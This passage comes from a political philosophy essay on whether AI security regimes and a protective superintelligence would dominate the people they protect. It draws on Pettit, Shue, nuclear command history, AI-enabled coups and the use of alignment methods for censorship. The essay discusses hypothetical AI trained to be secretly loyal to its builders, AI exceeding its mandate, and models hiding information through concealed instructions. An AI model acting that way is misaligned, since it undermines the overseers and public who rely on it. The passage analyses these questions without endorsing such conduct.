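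The comparison to a dog and its owner is vivid partly because of features the argument does not need. An owner decides what a dog eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds. A night-watchman superintelligence would leave all such matters to people, who might seldom think about the machine. But Sparrow's third step concerns what people could do if they disagreed with the machine, and they could do no more than a dog that disagreed with its owner.

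Sparrow considers two ways a friendly AI might avoid taking away people's freedom. It might ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow grants that this would be an improvement, but the machine would still be listening by choice. Or its makers might guarantee that it never acts against humanity. In his view, this would leave people free if the machine were unable to want to harm them. A machine that could want to, but never will, still dominates them because it could harm them if it wanted to.

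Simpson notes that Pettit normally requires a check on a person's will to come from outside, but also accepts an internal check if it disables the person, as a phobia does. An AI with something like a phobia of ruling people might therefore not dominate them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would be a genuine agent. He adds that permanently fixing its motives would be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong. Somebody would also have to install the phobia, and if the makers could remove it or design it to suit themselves, people would be subject to the makers.

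The same question about makers arises with much simpler software. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people, because they influence behaviour and opinion while users have almost no way to hold the algorithms or their developers to account. For example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to browse in private mode so that targeted advertisements do not spoil the surprise. Hamilton also describes an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will and leaves less to officials' discretion. They accept that it would not do so if the algorithm merely passed on its creators' will. Their argument suits a machine that applies a published rule, such as a fixed limit on computing power, much better than a superintelligence that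 has to decide for itself what counts as a catastrophe.

Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider research that might lead to superintelligence. The loss of freedom alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because other things are also at stake. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would call that a threat and not a promise. Most people would probably agree to it if the alternative were extinction.

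### Does it matter how unlikely interference is?

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), deny that an unused power to interfere takes away freedom by itself. In their view, a person's freedom depends on what they can do and how likely others are to prevent it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but spends his days alone, foraging and meditating. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

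Carter and Kramer can still explain why ordinary slaves are unfree. Real masters often interfere, and a slave who expects interference loses combinations of options even when he keeps each one separately. He may be able to speak his mind or keep his comfortable post, but not both. The disagreement with Pettit becomes sharp only if the master is certain or almost certain never to interfere.

Suppose that without a security regime, people have 100 options each and face a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would eliminate every option, so each person can expect to keep 90. A protector removes this danger but forbids two options and has a 0.1% chance of turning on everyone and closing the other 98. Each person can then expect to keep 98 × 0.999, or about 97.9 options. Carter and Kramer's approach therefore favours the protector.

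A republican would look at the same numbers differently. The chance of interference is the product of two other chances:

*chance of interference = chance that someone wants to interfere × chance of success if they do*

Suppose the 10% danger comes from a 20% chance that some group tries to destroy everything and a 50% chance that it would succeed. The protector has only a 0.1% chance of wanting to turn on people, but it would certainly succeed if it tried. Carter and Kramer care about the product of the two chances, which falls from 10% to 0.1% under the protector. Lovett and Pettit say that people need as much protection as possible whenever someone powerful wishes to interfere, however improbable that wish is. They therefore care chiefly about the chance of success, which rises from 50% to 100% under the protector.

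The table adds a protector that people can overrule and dismiss. Appeals slow it down, so it misses some dangers, and the total chance of loss is 1%.

| Arrangement | Options allowed | Chance of losing them all | Expected options | Chance that people could stop whoever turned on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 100 | 10% | 90 | 50% |
| Protector beyond anyone's control | 98 | 0.1% | 97.9 | 0% |
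| Protector that people can dismiss | 98 | 1% | 97.0 | 90% |

The uncontrolled protector ranks first by expected options, and living without a regime ranks last. Ranking by domination instead puts the protector that people can dismiss first and the uncontrolled one last. If the 10% danger were purely accidental, living without a regime would move to first place in the domination ranking, since an accident has no will and cannot dominate anyone, but the uncontrolled protector would still come last. A republican need not choose to live without a regime, and may accept the uncontrolled protector for the sake of survival while still counting the freedom people lose as a harm.

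The probability view is more convincing when the numbers are reliable. It is strange to say that people with 98 secure options are less free than people who may soon be dead. With 98 options left, the protector could have up to an 8% chance of turning on them before they would be better off without it. Simpson adds that Pettit's theory can also overlook a loss of freedom. If only uncontrolled interference takes away freedom, a prisoner locked up by a properly controlled state may not have lost his, which few people would accept.

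But an expected total is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. There is no record of irresistible protectors from which to estimate the 0.1%, and a superintelligence could influence much of the evidence that people would use. The total also depends on how long the protector rules. If the 10% danger covers a whole century and the 0.1% applies every year, the expected number of options under the regime after a hundred years is about 88.7, lower than without it. A power to dismiss the protector is useful even to someone who cares only about probabilities, because it limits the damage if the estimate is wrong.

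Kolodny thinks both sides may have misdescribed the slave's complaint. In his view, the slave is wronged by being someone's inferior, which is bad even if it takes away no freedom. This resembles Berlin's suggestion that people who demand self-rule often want recognition. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers Kolodny by defending the older idea that to be free is to choose as one wishes across a standard range of choices, with the law's protection, whatever others would prefer. A slave lacks that protection however much latitude the master allows, and Pettit counts any domination as some loss of freedom. The dispute is more about what to call the complaint than about whether the governed have one.

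### Could some group always dominate?

Simpson's main objection is that nobody could have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two can together. If one master is hostile and the other two refuse to join him, the slave clearly depends on their refusal. Simpson argues that the slave is also dominated if all three are benevolent, because he still has reason to keep them happy and only their goodwill protects him.

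Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste order, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If the villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, nobody will attack him. But only their own consciences prevent them from changing their minds and attacking together, and Pettit does not accept conscience as a safeguard.

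The state can protect the Dalit from the villagers, but it then becomes a possible master itself unless the people can resist it. Simpson argues that someone dominates every individual whether or not the people can resist. If they can join together to defeat a government, they can surely join together to crush one person, and if they can't, the government dominates them.

Pettit might deny that an unorganised crowd has any power until it acts. Simpson replies that holidaymakers on a beach have the power to rescue a swimmer by linking arms, even before they do so. Pettit himself also relies on the crowd's unused power to keep governments in check.

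Lovett and Pettit answer that people have a power together only if they are ready to use it. If a woman runs through a park every evening, any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and some might want to. But they don't know who else wants to, they have no plan, and asking around would be risky, so she can look them in the eye without fear. By contrast, in the segregated American South a Black customer in a café full of white people was in real danger. They all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help throw him out, so they dominated him even if nobody said a word.

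Lovett and Pettit argue that a democratic people can be ready to resist its government without being ready to attack individuals. Civic groups, traditions of protest and shared norms help people unite against an abuse of power, and the same norms would lead them to oppose anyone who tried to organise an attack on a neighbour.

This reply defeats the claim that every possible group dominates everyone, but it doesn't fully answer Simpson's objection. Norms against attacking individuals protect popular people better than unpopular ones. The Athenians had a regular procedure for banishing a citizen, and all of them knew how to use it, so on Lovett and Pettit's terms they did dominate Aristides. Lovett and Pettit also accept that a slave may have good reason to fear masters who have not yet organised but easily could. They say his fear then comes from the *probability* that domination will begin,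 so in such cases they reason somewhat as Carter and Kramer do.

If Simpson is right, people who live under a protector that no coalition could resist have not lost republican freedom, because they never had it. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with reliance on other people's virtue, and he remarks that machines might one day protect people without anyone's will being involved. The Friendly AI problem would then be worth solving after all, since a protector with good enough motives would leave people free. Relying on a protector would still differ from relying on neighbours, because a single change in the protector's motives would be enough to endanger everybody, while many neighbours would have to turn against a person at once.

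Lovett and Pettit reply that people keep their freedom under a strong state because they know that others would join them in resisting it and they have some idea how to resist. Courage, organisation and better civic habits would not enable people to resist an irresistible protector, so by this account it would dominate everyone.

### When the ruler outthinks the ruled

Pettit's remedies assume that citizens can understand a decision well enough to object to it. Tony Rost, director of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) that theories of government in general depend on this assumption. Rost calls it cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have the same basic kind of mind, so the ruled can follow their rulers' reasons and judge their work.

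To test the assumption, Rost imagines a single AI system that is far more capable than any human institution in most matters of government. A constitution limits it to a defined task, such as monitoring existential risks. National and local governments keep all their other powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost also supposes that the system at least tries to do its job. This is close to the most careful security regime anyone could ask for. He then judges it by six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

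| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer, and sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Acceptance of correction and shutdown | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Effective means for the governed to contest and direct it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
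| Subsidiarity | Action only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Failure without wider collapse | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost bases the legitimacy failure on John Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to assess the reasons for political power. He distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Researchers may remove opacity with better tools for looking inside AI systems, but seeing a system's reasoning will not help if human minds cannot follow it. He expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case, because the system is valuable for thinking in ways that people cannot.

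People protected by a more capable AI lack freedom in the sense of non-domination, even if the AI never abuses its power, because that power comes from the capability gap between them. When a human agency becomes too powerful, people can change its mandate or replace its officials. But Rost argues that a formal right to override the AI is worth little if people cannot use it in practice.

His subsidiarity argument is that the system's task would grow. Legislatures would see how well it worked and give it more to do. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards, and because problems overlap, it would keep finding reasons to act in neighbouring fields. The system would also fail on resilience, because everything would depend on it.

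Rost also thinks separate safeguards would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. Understanding a superintelligence's reasons, judging its answers and contesting its decisions would all depend on its overseers' ability to evaluate it.

He considers the objection that he has built his result into the framework by judging a nonhuman ruler against democratic standards. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions: central banks do fairly well on accountability, while a secret sentencing algorithm that courts used in Wisconsin does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but none of his examples has the enormous capability gap that decides the AI's case. A better test would be whether any arrangement with such a gap could pass.

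Rost's definition of radical asymmetry makes the problem worse. He calls an asymmetry radical when it "degrades governance mechanisms that function under the bounded asymmetries" of existing institutions, so radical asymmetry damages those mechanisms by definition. He still has to show that a superintelligence with a limited task would create such an asymmetry, and to argue this separately for each of the four failures.

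The non-domination argument has to show that superior thinking leads to uncontrollable power. A system could be much cleverer than its overseers and still have no way to stop them from cutting its electricity. Rost says that limits that hold however capable the system is would count as a solution to corrigibility, although nobody has demonstrated any. Such limits would also remove much of the system's uncontrolled power, so it is odd that he treats corrigibility as a technical problem and non-domination as one that needs new theory. His point still partly holds, because people who can only switch a protector off may be unable to tell when they should, and they would have little control over its decisions.

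The legitimacy failure depends on accepting Rawls's standard and on assuming that a danger that is hard to discover is also hard to explain. A superintelligence might find a dangerous flaw through reasoning that nobody could follow, then give the inspectors a short test that shows the flaw. Citizens could assess the result without following the reasoning. This would work for some dangers, such as a model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, but it would work badly for a forecast that a harmless-looking model will cause disaster in ten years.

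Rost's protector fails on resilience largely because he imagines a single system, and he accepts that several systems checking one another might do better. His argument about subsidiarity relies least on definitions. It is a prediction about politics, and it has some support from the history of emergency powers, which governments have often extended and kept. It is also a problem for anyone who trusts a narrow mandate to protect self-government, because if the protector performs well, people will have good reasons to widen its mandate and may approve each step in a fair vote.

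## Can security be guaranteed to people who have no say?

Rost fears that people would vote a successful protector more and more power. This may matter even to someone who cares only about survival. Domination by itself kills nobody, but a protector might later neglect or attack people, and those who had given up control could not stop it. Survival may therefore depend on having a say. Henry Shue argued for this kind of connection between security and participation, and the history of nuclear weapons is the closest test of it.

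### Safe by luck and safe by right

In *Basic Rights* (1980), Shue distinguishes having something from having a right to it. People have a right to security if they can justifiably demand that society guarantee it against standard threats (serious dangers that people can foresee and do something about). The guarantee need not be perfect. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) sets out its three parts: social institutions must not take people's security away, they must protect people from others who would, and they must help anyone this protection fails. A man who lives unharmed in a country without police or courts is safe by luck, but he does not have security as a right.

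Shue calls a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. Security is basic because anyone who can threaten violence can stop people from using their other rights. If a gang can beat its critics and go unpunished, people can speak freely only until the gang objects to what they say. An employer has similar power over workers who would starve without their wages, so Shue also counts subsistence as a basic right.

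The book's third chapter, *Liberty* (Shue, 2020, in the anniversary edition), extends the argument to political participation. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People have security as a right only if society guarantees it against standard threats.
2. The authorities that provide security can also take it away, through malice, neglect or error. They have done so often enough to count as a standard threat.
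3. A guarantee against the authorities cannot depend on their own goodwill, so somebody else must be able to make them change course.
4. The people under their protection can do this only if they have real influence over the choice of institutions and policies, and over how these work in cases that directly affect them.
5. People without such influence may be safe, but they do not have security as a right.

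A kindly dictator could therefore keep his subjects safe without giving them a right to safety, because their safety would depend on his discretion. The same is true of the halted training run. The inspectors caught the dangerous model, but nobody could have made them act if they had overlooked it, taken a bribe or decided that the people at risk lived too far away to matter. Pettit would object that these people lack freedom, while Shue would object that their protection is unreliable, which should trouble even someone who does not care about freedom.

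Shue argued against the "trade-off" thesis, which holds that poor countries can probably feed their people only by restricting their liberties. He noticed that both repressive rulers and supposed friends of liberty in rich countries had come to accept it. People who say the public must give up control over AI in return for safety are proposing a similar trade. If Shue is right, the trade is a bad one, because people who give up control also give up the guarantee of safety.

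The argument is weakest where it moves from requiring an outside check to requiring a check by the protected people themselves. Hong Kong's residents did not directly elect any of their colonial legislators until 1991, yet for decades they had competent police and independent courts. Their governor answered to London, so British voters and ministers supplied some of the outside check. Shue could reply that a guarantee that depends on other people is weak, because British voters had little reason to pay attention to Hong Kong. Foreigners under an American AI safety regime would be in much the same position. They would benefit from American courts and elections as long as Americans happened to want the same protection.

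### Can people have one right without the others?

In a note to *Basic Rights*, Shue calls the enjoyment of basic rights "an all-or-nothing matter", because each is necessary to all the others and to every lesser right. If participation is a basic right, then people who cannot participate have no rights in the full sense, even if the police treat them well.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks one example refutes this. Kidnappers hold a man for ransom, treat him roughly and give him no food or water. He has no security, subsistence, freedom of movement or part in politics. But his country's constitution forbids the government to strip anyone of nationality arbitrarily, its courts enforce the rule, an international court monitors compliance, and the kidnappers have no interest in his passport. Pogge sees no reason to doubt that the man still fully enjoys his right to a nationality.

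Yonehara replies that the man has his nationality but does not enjoy it as a right. For the example to count against Shue, the man must live where society guarantees nobody's security. In such a place, traffickers could seize people's identity papers and sell the people abroad. The UN refugee agency has warned that trafficking victims can become stateless in practice if their home country does not help them. The kidnappers could change their minds and traffic the man in this way, and nobody would rescue him.

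This reply works only because Yonehara adds background details to Pogge's example. Pogge's victim could also live in an ordinary country where the police are looking for him. He would then still have security as a right in Shue's sense, because a guarantee may fail in a particular case, and the example would not count against the theory. But Pogge could describe a third country, which protects nationality very well, including by rescuing trafficked citizens, and neglects every other kind of violence. That country is odd but possible, and it shows that "all or nothing" is too strong. A weaker claim survives, that a person without a basic right can keep other things only until someone powerful wants them.

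The weaker claim is enough for the question about AI. A protector that people cannot influence has leverage over them if it can threaten to withdraw its protection, or to do nothing while someone else attacks. Even if it never made the threat, a legislature that depended on it for the country's survival would think hard before cutting the protector's budget or investigating its staff.

### Does a guarantee require democracy?

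In *Is there a human right to democracy?*, the political philosopher David Miller (2015) argues that there is no such right. He holds that human rights secure what people need for a minimally decent life, which they can have without democracy. A right to democracy would therefore have to be justified by the protection it gives to other rights, as the right to a fair trial is. Because rights impose duties on other people, Miller allows only the least demanding right that gives enough protection.

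Miller then asks which parts of democracy protect people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Miller points out that Sen's conditions, which include regular elections, opposition parties and newspapers free to criticise, also held in Britain in 1832, when about 5% of the population could vote. Perhaps the newspapers mattered more than equal votes.

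The wider evidence is mixed. Among countries with annual incomes below $2,000 per person, democracies have lower child mortality and higher school enrolment than autocracies. But a statistical analysis of state repression that Miller quotes found that only fully developed democracies repress their people less, and that adding some democratic elements to an autocracy did not reduce repression. In ethnically divided societies, sudden elections can increase violence, because a leader can win by stirring up the majority against a minority.

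Miller still concludes that everyone has a human right to political inclusion. This right must give people the power to check those who decide, for example by voting them out of office or rejecting their decisions in a referendum, so free speech alone is not enough. The votes need not be equal, and some groups might hold vetoes over matters that especially concern them.

Miller therefore rejects a right to democracy but not Shue's main point, and he helps show what that point requires. A security regime would not have to put every decision to a majority vote, but it would have to let the governed remove its directors or overturn its policies. A panel that only advised the inspectorate would fail his test. The findings on repression also give reason to be wary of half-measures, although they concern whole states, and in a working democracy courts and newspapers can help protect people subject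 to a single agency.

### Who is competent to decide?

Even people who accept Shue's argument for ordinary policing may make an exception for catastrophes because they think ordinary citizens cannot understand them. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, examined this exception in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought that Americans had in effect already put nuclear decisions under guardianship, and that the public had never controlled those decisions.

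The case for guardianship, which goes back to Plato, is that ruling well takes knowledge and good character, and the few people who have enough of both should rule. Everyone already accepts a version of this for children. Defenders of guardianship add that most adults know as little about nuclear strategy as a child knows about household finance.

Dahl answers by distinguishing technical competence from moral competence. Technical competence is knowing how to reach a goal, such as building a missile that survives an attack. Moral competence is the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing and what to give up for them, together with the will to act on that judgment. An expert on missiles has no special claim to moral competence, and years of specialised work may even narrow a person's view of what is at stake. Dahl adds that much of what strategists offer as technical knowledge is guesswork,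 since nobody has data on how a nuclear war would go.

He also distinguishes delegating a decision from giving it up. A patient who relies on a surgeon's knowledge can still refuse the operation, much as Constant's rich man can dismiss his steward, but a guardian's subjects have no such power.

The best case for leaving catastrophic risk to experts starts from a goal they share with citizens. Nearly everyone wants to avoid mass death, so only the technical question of how to avoid it remains, and experts don't need to be morally superior to answer it. Mistakes may be impossible to correct, which removes the usual democratic remedy of trying a policy and voting it out. A public debate about which pathogens a model can help make would teach the people the regime is trying to stop. Each voter also has very little influence on the result, so has little reason to spend months studying the danger.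 And the people with most to lose from extinction include future generations, who cannot vote, so an assembly of living voters might well accept too much risk on their behalf.

These are good reasons for experts to make many of the decisions. But the remaining questions are not only technical, because people who agree on the goal can still disagree about what they would risk or give up for it. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model would add a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose the model would also speed up research on antibiotics and save 2,000 lives a year. Someone who counts expected deaths would release it, but someone who thinks a society should never gamble with its own collapse would not. Someone else might ask whether the people at risk from the pandemic are the same people who would get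 the antibiotics. Biologists can improve all three estimates without settling this disagreement.

The argument about future generations can also be used against rule by experts. Experts have no mandate from future generations either, and an expert body that no one can control any longer could lock those generations into its mistakes.

### Between anarchy and hierarchy

Shue's argument requires someone to guarantee security, and some threats cross every border. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, concludes that Shue's theory implies a duty to establish a world government. Woodward argues that the coercive power such a government would need would undermine other rights that follow from the same theory, so no set of institutions could guarantee all of them. An international inspectorate that could shut down any data centre raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since it would be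 powerful enough to stop any AI developer and would need safeguards against misuse of that power.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), a history of what he calls republican security theory, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are exposed to violence from their neighbours when they have no common authority (anarchy), and from the authority itself when nobody can restrain it (hierarchy). Hobbes feared anarchy so much that he accepted hierarchy. Deudney interprets republics historically as arrangements for escaping both. Their members bind one another through divided powers, elections, federal unions and control over arms, so that no member can easily attack the rest and no central authority can easily rule them all. He calls this third condition *negarchy*.

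How much restraint people need depends on their weapons. When armies took weeks to cross a mountain range, separate states could live in anarchy at a tolerable risk. Now major states can destroy one another with missiles that arrive in half an hour, and Deudney concludes that anarchy among states has become as incompatible with security as anarchy among individuals always was. He proposes that states restrain one another by mutual agreement, especially through arms control, rather than submit to a single ruler.

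His favourite example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states gave up their independence in war and diplomacy but kept militias and wide powers. The union held for seventy years without a strong central army. But it also protected slavery and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, so it gives only limited support to the claim that mutual restraint provides security.

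Deudney also thinks that nuclear weapons damage republics from within. If a president has only minutes to respond to an attack, nobody else can take part in the decision, so a state with divided powers leaves its most important choice to something like an absolute monarch. A fast-moving danger from AI would put the same pressure on any institution that guarded against it.

### Who controlled nuclear weapons?

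For eighty years, small groups of officials have guarded against nuclear war with weapons that could also start one. Their record is the best available evidence on whether guardians keep people safe, although it covers only a few countries and much of it is still secret.

| Decision or event | Who knew at the time | What emerged, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The United States builds the atomic bomb, 1942–45 | A few leaders in Congress, who helped to pass about $2 billion in funding unexplained to other members | The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project in August 1945 |
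| Britain decides to build its own bomb, January 1947 | A small committee of ministers, without the full cabinet | A minister told Parliament in May 1948 |
| President Eisenhower lets some commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order in an emergency, late 1950s | Senior officials and officers | Researchers published declassified documents in 1998 |
| A bomber breaks up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and drops two hydrogen bombs, January 1961 | The public knew of the crash | A memo published in 2013 concluded that one simple switch had prevented an explosion |

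The secrecy of Eisenhower's instructions distorted the 1964 presidential election. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, suggested giving NATO's commander some authority over battlefield nuclear weapons. President Johnson attacked him for it and told voters that the president alone controlled the weapons, although Johnson had kept Eisenhower's emergency instructions in force. Voters who preferred Johnson's stated policy did not know that he wasn't following it.

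Experts also failed in the way we would expect from Dahl's distinction. In December 1960, officers presented the first unified American plan for nuclear war to the civilian and military leadership. Under the plan, an all-out attack on the Soviet Union would also have struck China, even if China had not entered the war. Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon consultant at the time, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected about 325 million deaths in the two countries within six months. John Rubel, an official who attended the briefing, recalled that only General David Shoup of the Marines objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese people over a war that China might not have joined. The planners had solved a hard technical problem, but hardly anyone at the briefing questioned the plan's aim, and people outside the room had no way to question it.

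People outside the military have sometimes made nuclear weapons safer. Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American bases in Europe and found nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry on guard. The committee pressed the new president, John F. Kennedy, to put locks on the weapons, and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for those in Europe. The military had tolerated the poor security until elected officials saw it. Those officials had security clearances, so the example supports scrutiny by representatives but not making everything public.

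The wider public influenced tests, budgets and treaties. In the late 1950s scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth, which showed that radioactive strontium from weapons tests was entering people's bodies. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests above ground. In 1982 about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year.

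Neither voters nor legislators gained control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the system is designed to make them carry out an authentic one quickly. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. In 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority, the first by that committee or its House counterpart since 1976. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a law to forbid a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war, but it has not passed.

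Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement is incompatible with the American constitution and with any social contract. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that an assembly has to debate the reasons first. She also reads the Second Amendment's right to bear arms as spreading military power through the population. In a conventional war, a leader must persuade large numbers of people to fight, and they can ask questions, desert or refuse. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because one person can order the deaths of millions and a few dozen others can carry out the order. Scarry concludes that people must choose between democracy and nuclear weapons, and she calls for abolishing the weapons.

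Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, since most lawyers treat it as an individual right to keep guns. Soldiers are also a less reliable brake on war than she needs them to be, since conscripts on all sides fought through four years of the First World War. And abolition would leave the problem of a state that cheats. But her central observation does not depend on constitutional law. A ruler who needs many people's cooperation has to take their opinions into account, and a weapon that a few people can operate removes that need.

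No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weaker evidence for guardianship than its defenders may think. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. The record therefore doesn't show whether the system was safe or was dangerous but lucky, and the Goldsboro memo suggests that luck played a part. The record also doesn't show whether public control would have been safer, since no nuclear state has tried it.

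### When rulers no longer need many people

Advanced AI could extend the problem Scarry describes from nuclear war to government in general. Coups have always needed helpers, who can refuse to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They are concerned with deliberate seizures of power, not the slow loss of influence that other writers call gradual disempowerment.

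Suppose a plot needs 100 people, any of whom could defeat it by refusing to help or raising the alarm, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, the chance rises to about 86%. Real conspirators choose loyal helpers and influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer helpers would still make a plot easier.

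Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could give a small group this advantage. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. The builders of a system could train it to be secretly loyal to them, and AI systems might pass that loyalty on if they later designed their own successors. Finally, a few people at a company or in a government might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons.

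A security regime could make exclusive access more likely. To keep dangerous models away from terrorists, it would limit who may build and use them, and its own staff would need strong models to test the others. By monitoring data centres, they would also learn which rivals were catching up. The regime would therefore be attractive to capture for people who wanted to seize power, even if its founders were honest.

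Giving many people access to dangerous models, the obvious remedy, could cause the catastrophe that the regime exists to prevent. Suppose that each group with a copy of such a model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, by malice or accident. If the groups are independent, the total yearly risk is about 0.3% with three groups and about 63% with a thousand. Giving everyone else weapons to balance one side's AI-controlled weapons has the same drawback. If developers published their models so that anyone could search them for hidden loyalties, anyone could also remove the safeguards.

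Access and control are separate, however. A regime can give more people the power to refuse the use of a dangerous system, and so to stop its misuse, without giving them copies they could misuse themselves. Nuclear forces already do this when they require two officers to turn their keys together, which gives neither of them a weapon of his own. A regime could likewise keep very few copies of a dangerous model and require several institutions to approve its use. Independent auditors could search it for hidden loyalties without publishing it. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, rules against AI systems helping with coups, and access for several parts of government instead of one office.

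Shared control also has risks. If five institutions must all agree before the regime halts a training run, any one of them can block a halt that would have saved millions of lives. A regime can reduce this danger by letting one institution order a short halt and requiring the others to agree to extend it. But plotters could use the power to halt to stop a competitor at a decisive moment. An AI system that refuses to join a coup would restore something like the conscience of the Alpha unit. But somebody has to define a coup, and whoever trains the system may train it to recognise only coups by its owner's enemies.

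### Safety methods as tools of censorship

A protector can also weaken people's control by limiting what they know. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) is a position paper about alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. It argues that these methods work equally well whoever decides what behavior is intended. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. The paper traces this dual use through three stages of model development.

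| Stage | Use for safety | Documented use for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Removing unsafe or private material | Chinese companies filter out text that contains politically sensitive keywords |
| Training the model's behaviour | Teaching it to refuse dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000–10,000 test prompts that models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
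| Controlling the finished model | Adding hidden instructions, and filters that block harmful answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal after writing it |

Filtering the training data takes enormous computing resources, but it determines what the model knows. Hidden instructions take almost no resources and work at once, though users can sometimes get round them. Private owners can use them as easily as governments. Ball and Hackemann cite changes to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, apparently made through its hidden instructions, that made it promote his political views. Some of these changes also led it to praise Hitler.

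Censorship can spread without anyone intending it. Western models give less information about some subjects when questioned in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese government controls have shaped much of the training text available in that script. People may therefore receive answers censored through the controls of a government that has no authority over them, from a company that never agreed to censor anything.

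Restrictions on what AI models may discuss are most worrying when they cover the security regime itself. A body that can order models to refuse questions about pathogens could also order them to refuse questions about its own errors. Users might not notice, since a system that refuses to answer may know the answer but be under instructions to withhold it, as Hackemann points out in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026). People would then lose the information they need to challenge or dismiss their protectors, and Shue's guarantee would fail without any use of force.

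The paper's cases show that censors use these methods, but not how much safety research has helped them. China filtered search engines and newspapers long before chatbots existed, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban foreign models. They predict that better safeguards will make censorship harder to escape. Testing this would require measuring whether each improvement in safeguards against dangerous requests also makes political refusals harder to get around, which the paper does not do.

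The opposite policy also has dangers. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, can give users a banned history book, but it may also give them instructions for a weapon. A libertarian might still welcome jailbreaks as a kind of "freedom insurance", comparable to software for getting round internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because criminals and terrorists could use unrestricted models to hurt people, and the danger would grow as AI systems acted with less supervision.

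They recommend public oversight, competition between models, and tests that reveal what a model suppresses even if its maker refuses to cooperate. Competition helps citizens notice when one model refuses a question that another answers, but it helps less if a regime imposes the same refusals on every model. More developers also means more groups that could make a dangerous mistake. Outside tests avoid that risk because they give people information about a model without giving them its most dangerous abilities. For example, testers could report that a model refuses to discuss the safety agency's failures without publishing any of their questions about pathogens. But if the state itself is the censor, people who learn of the suppression still need some power over the state to end it.

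## How much say do the proposed safety regimes leave to the governed?

People who propose security regimes usually explain in detail how the regime would stop a disaster, but only briefly how anyone could correct the regime. Four proposals cover most of the range. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines worldwide policing that would catch attackers before they act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban in a single sentence. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a blog post by an alignment researcher, proposes having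 an artificial superintelligence (ASI) police the world.

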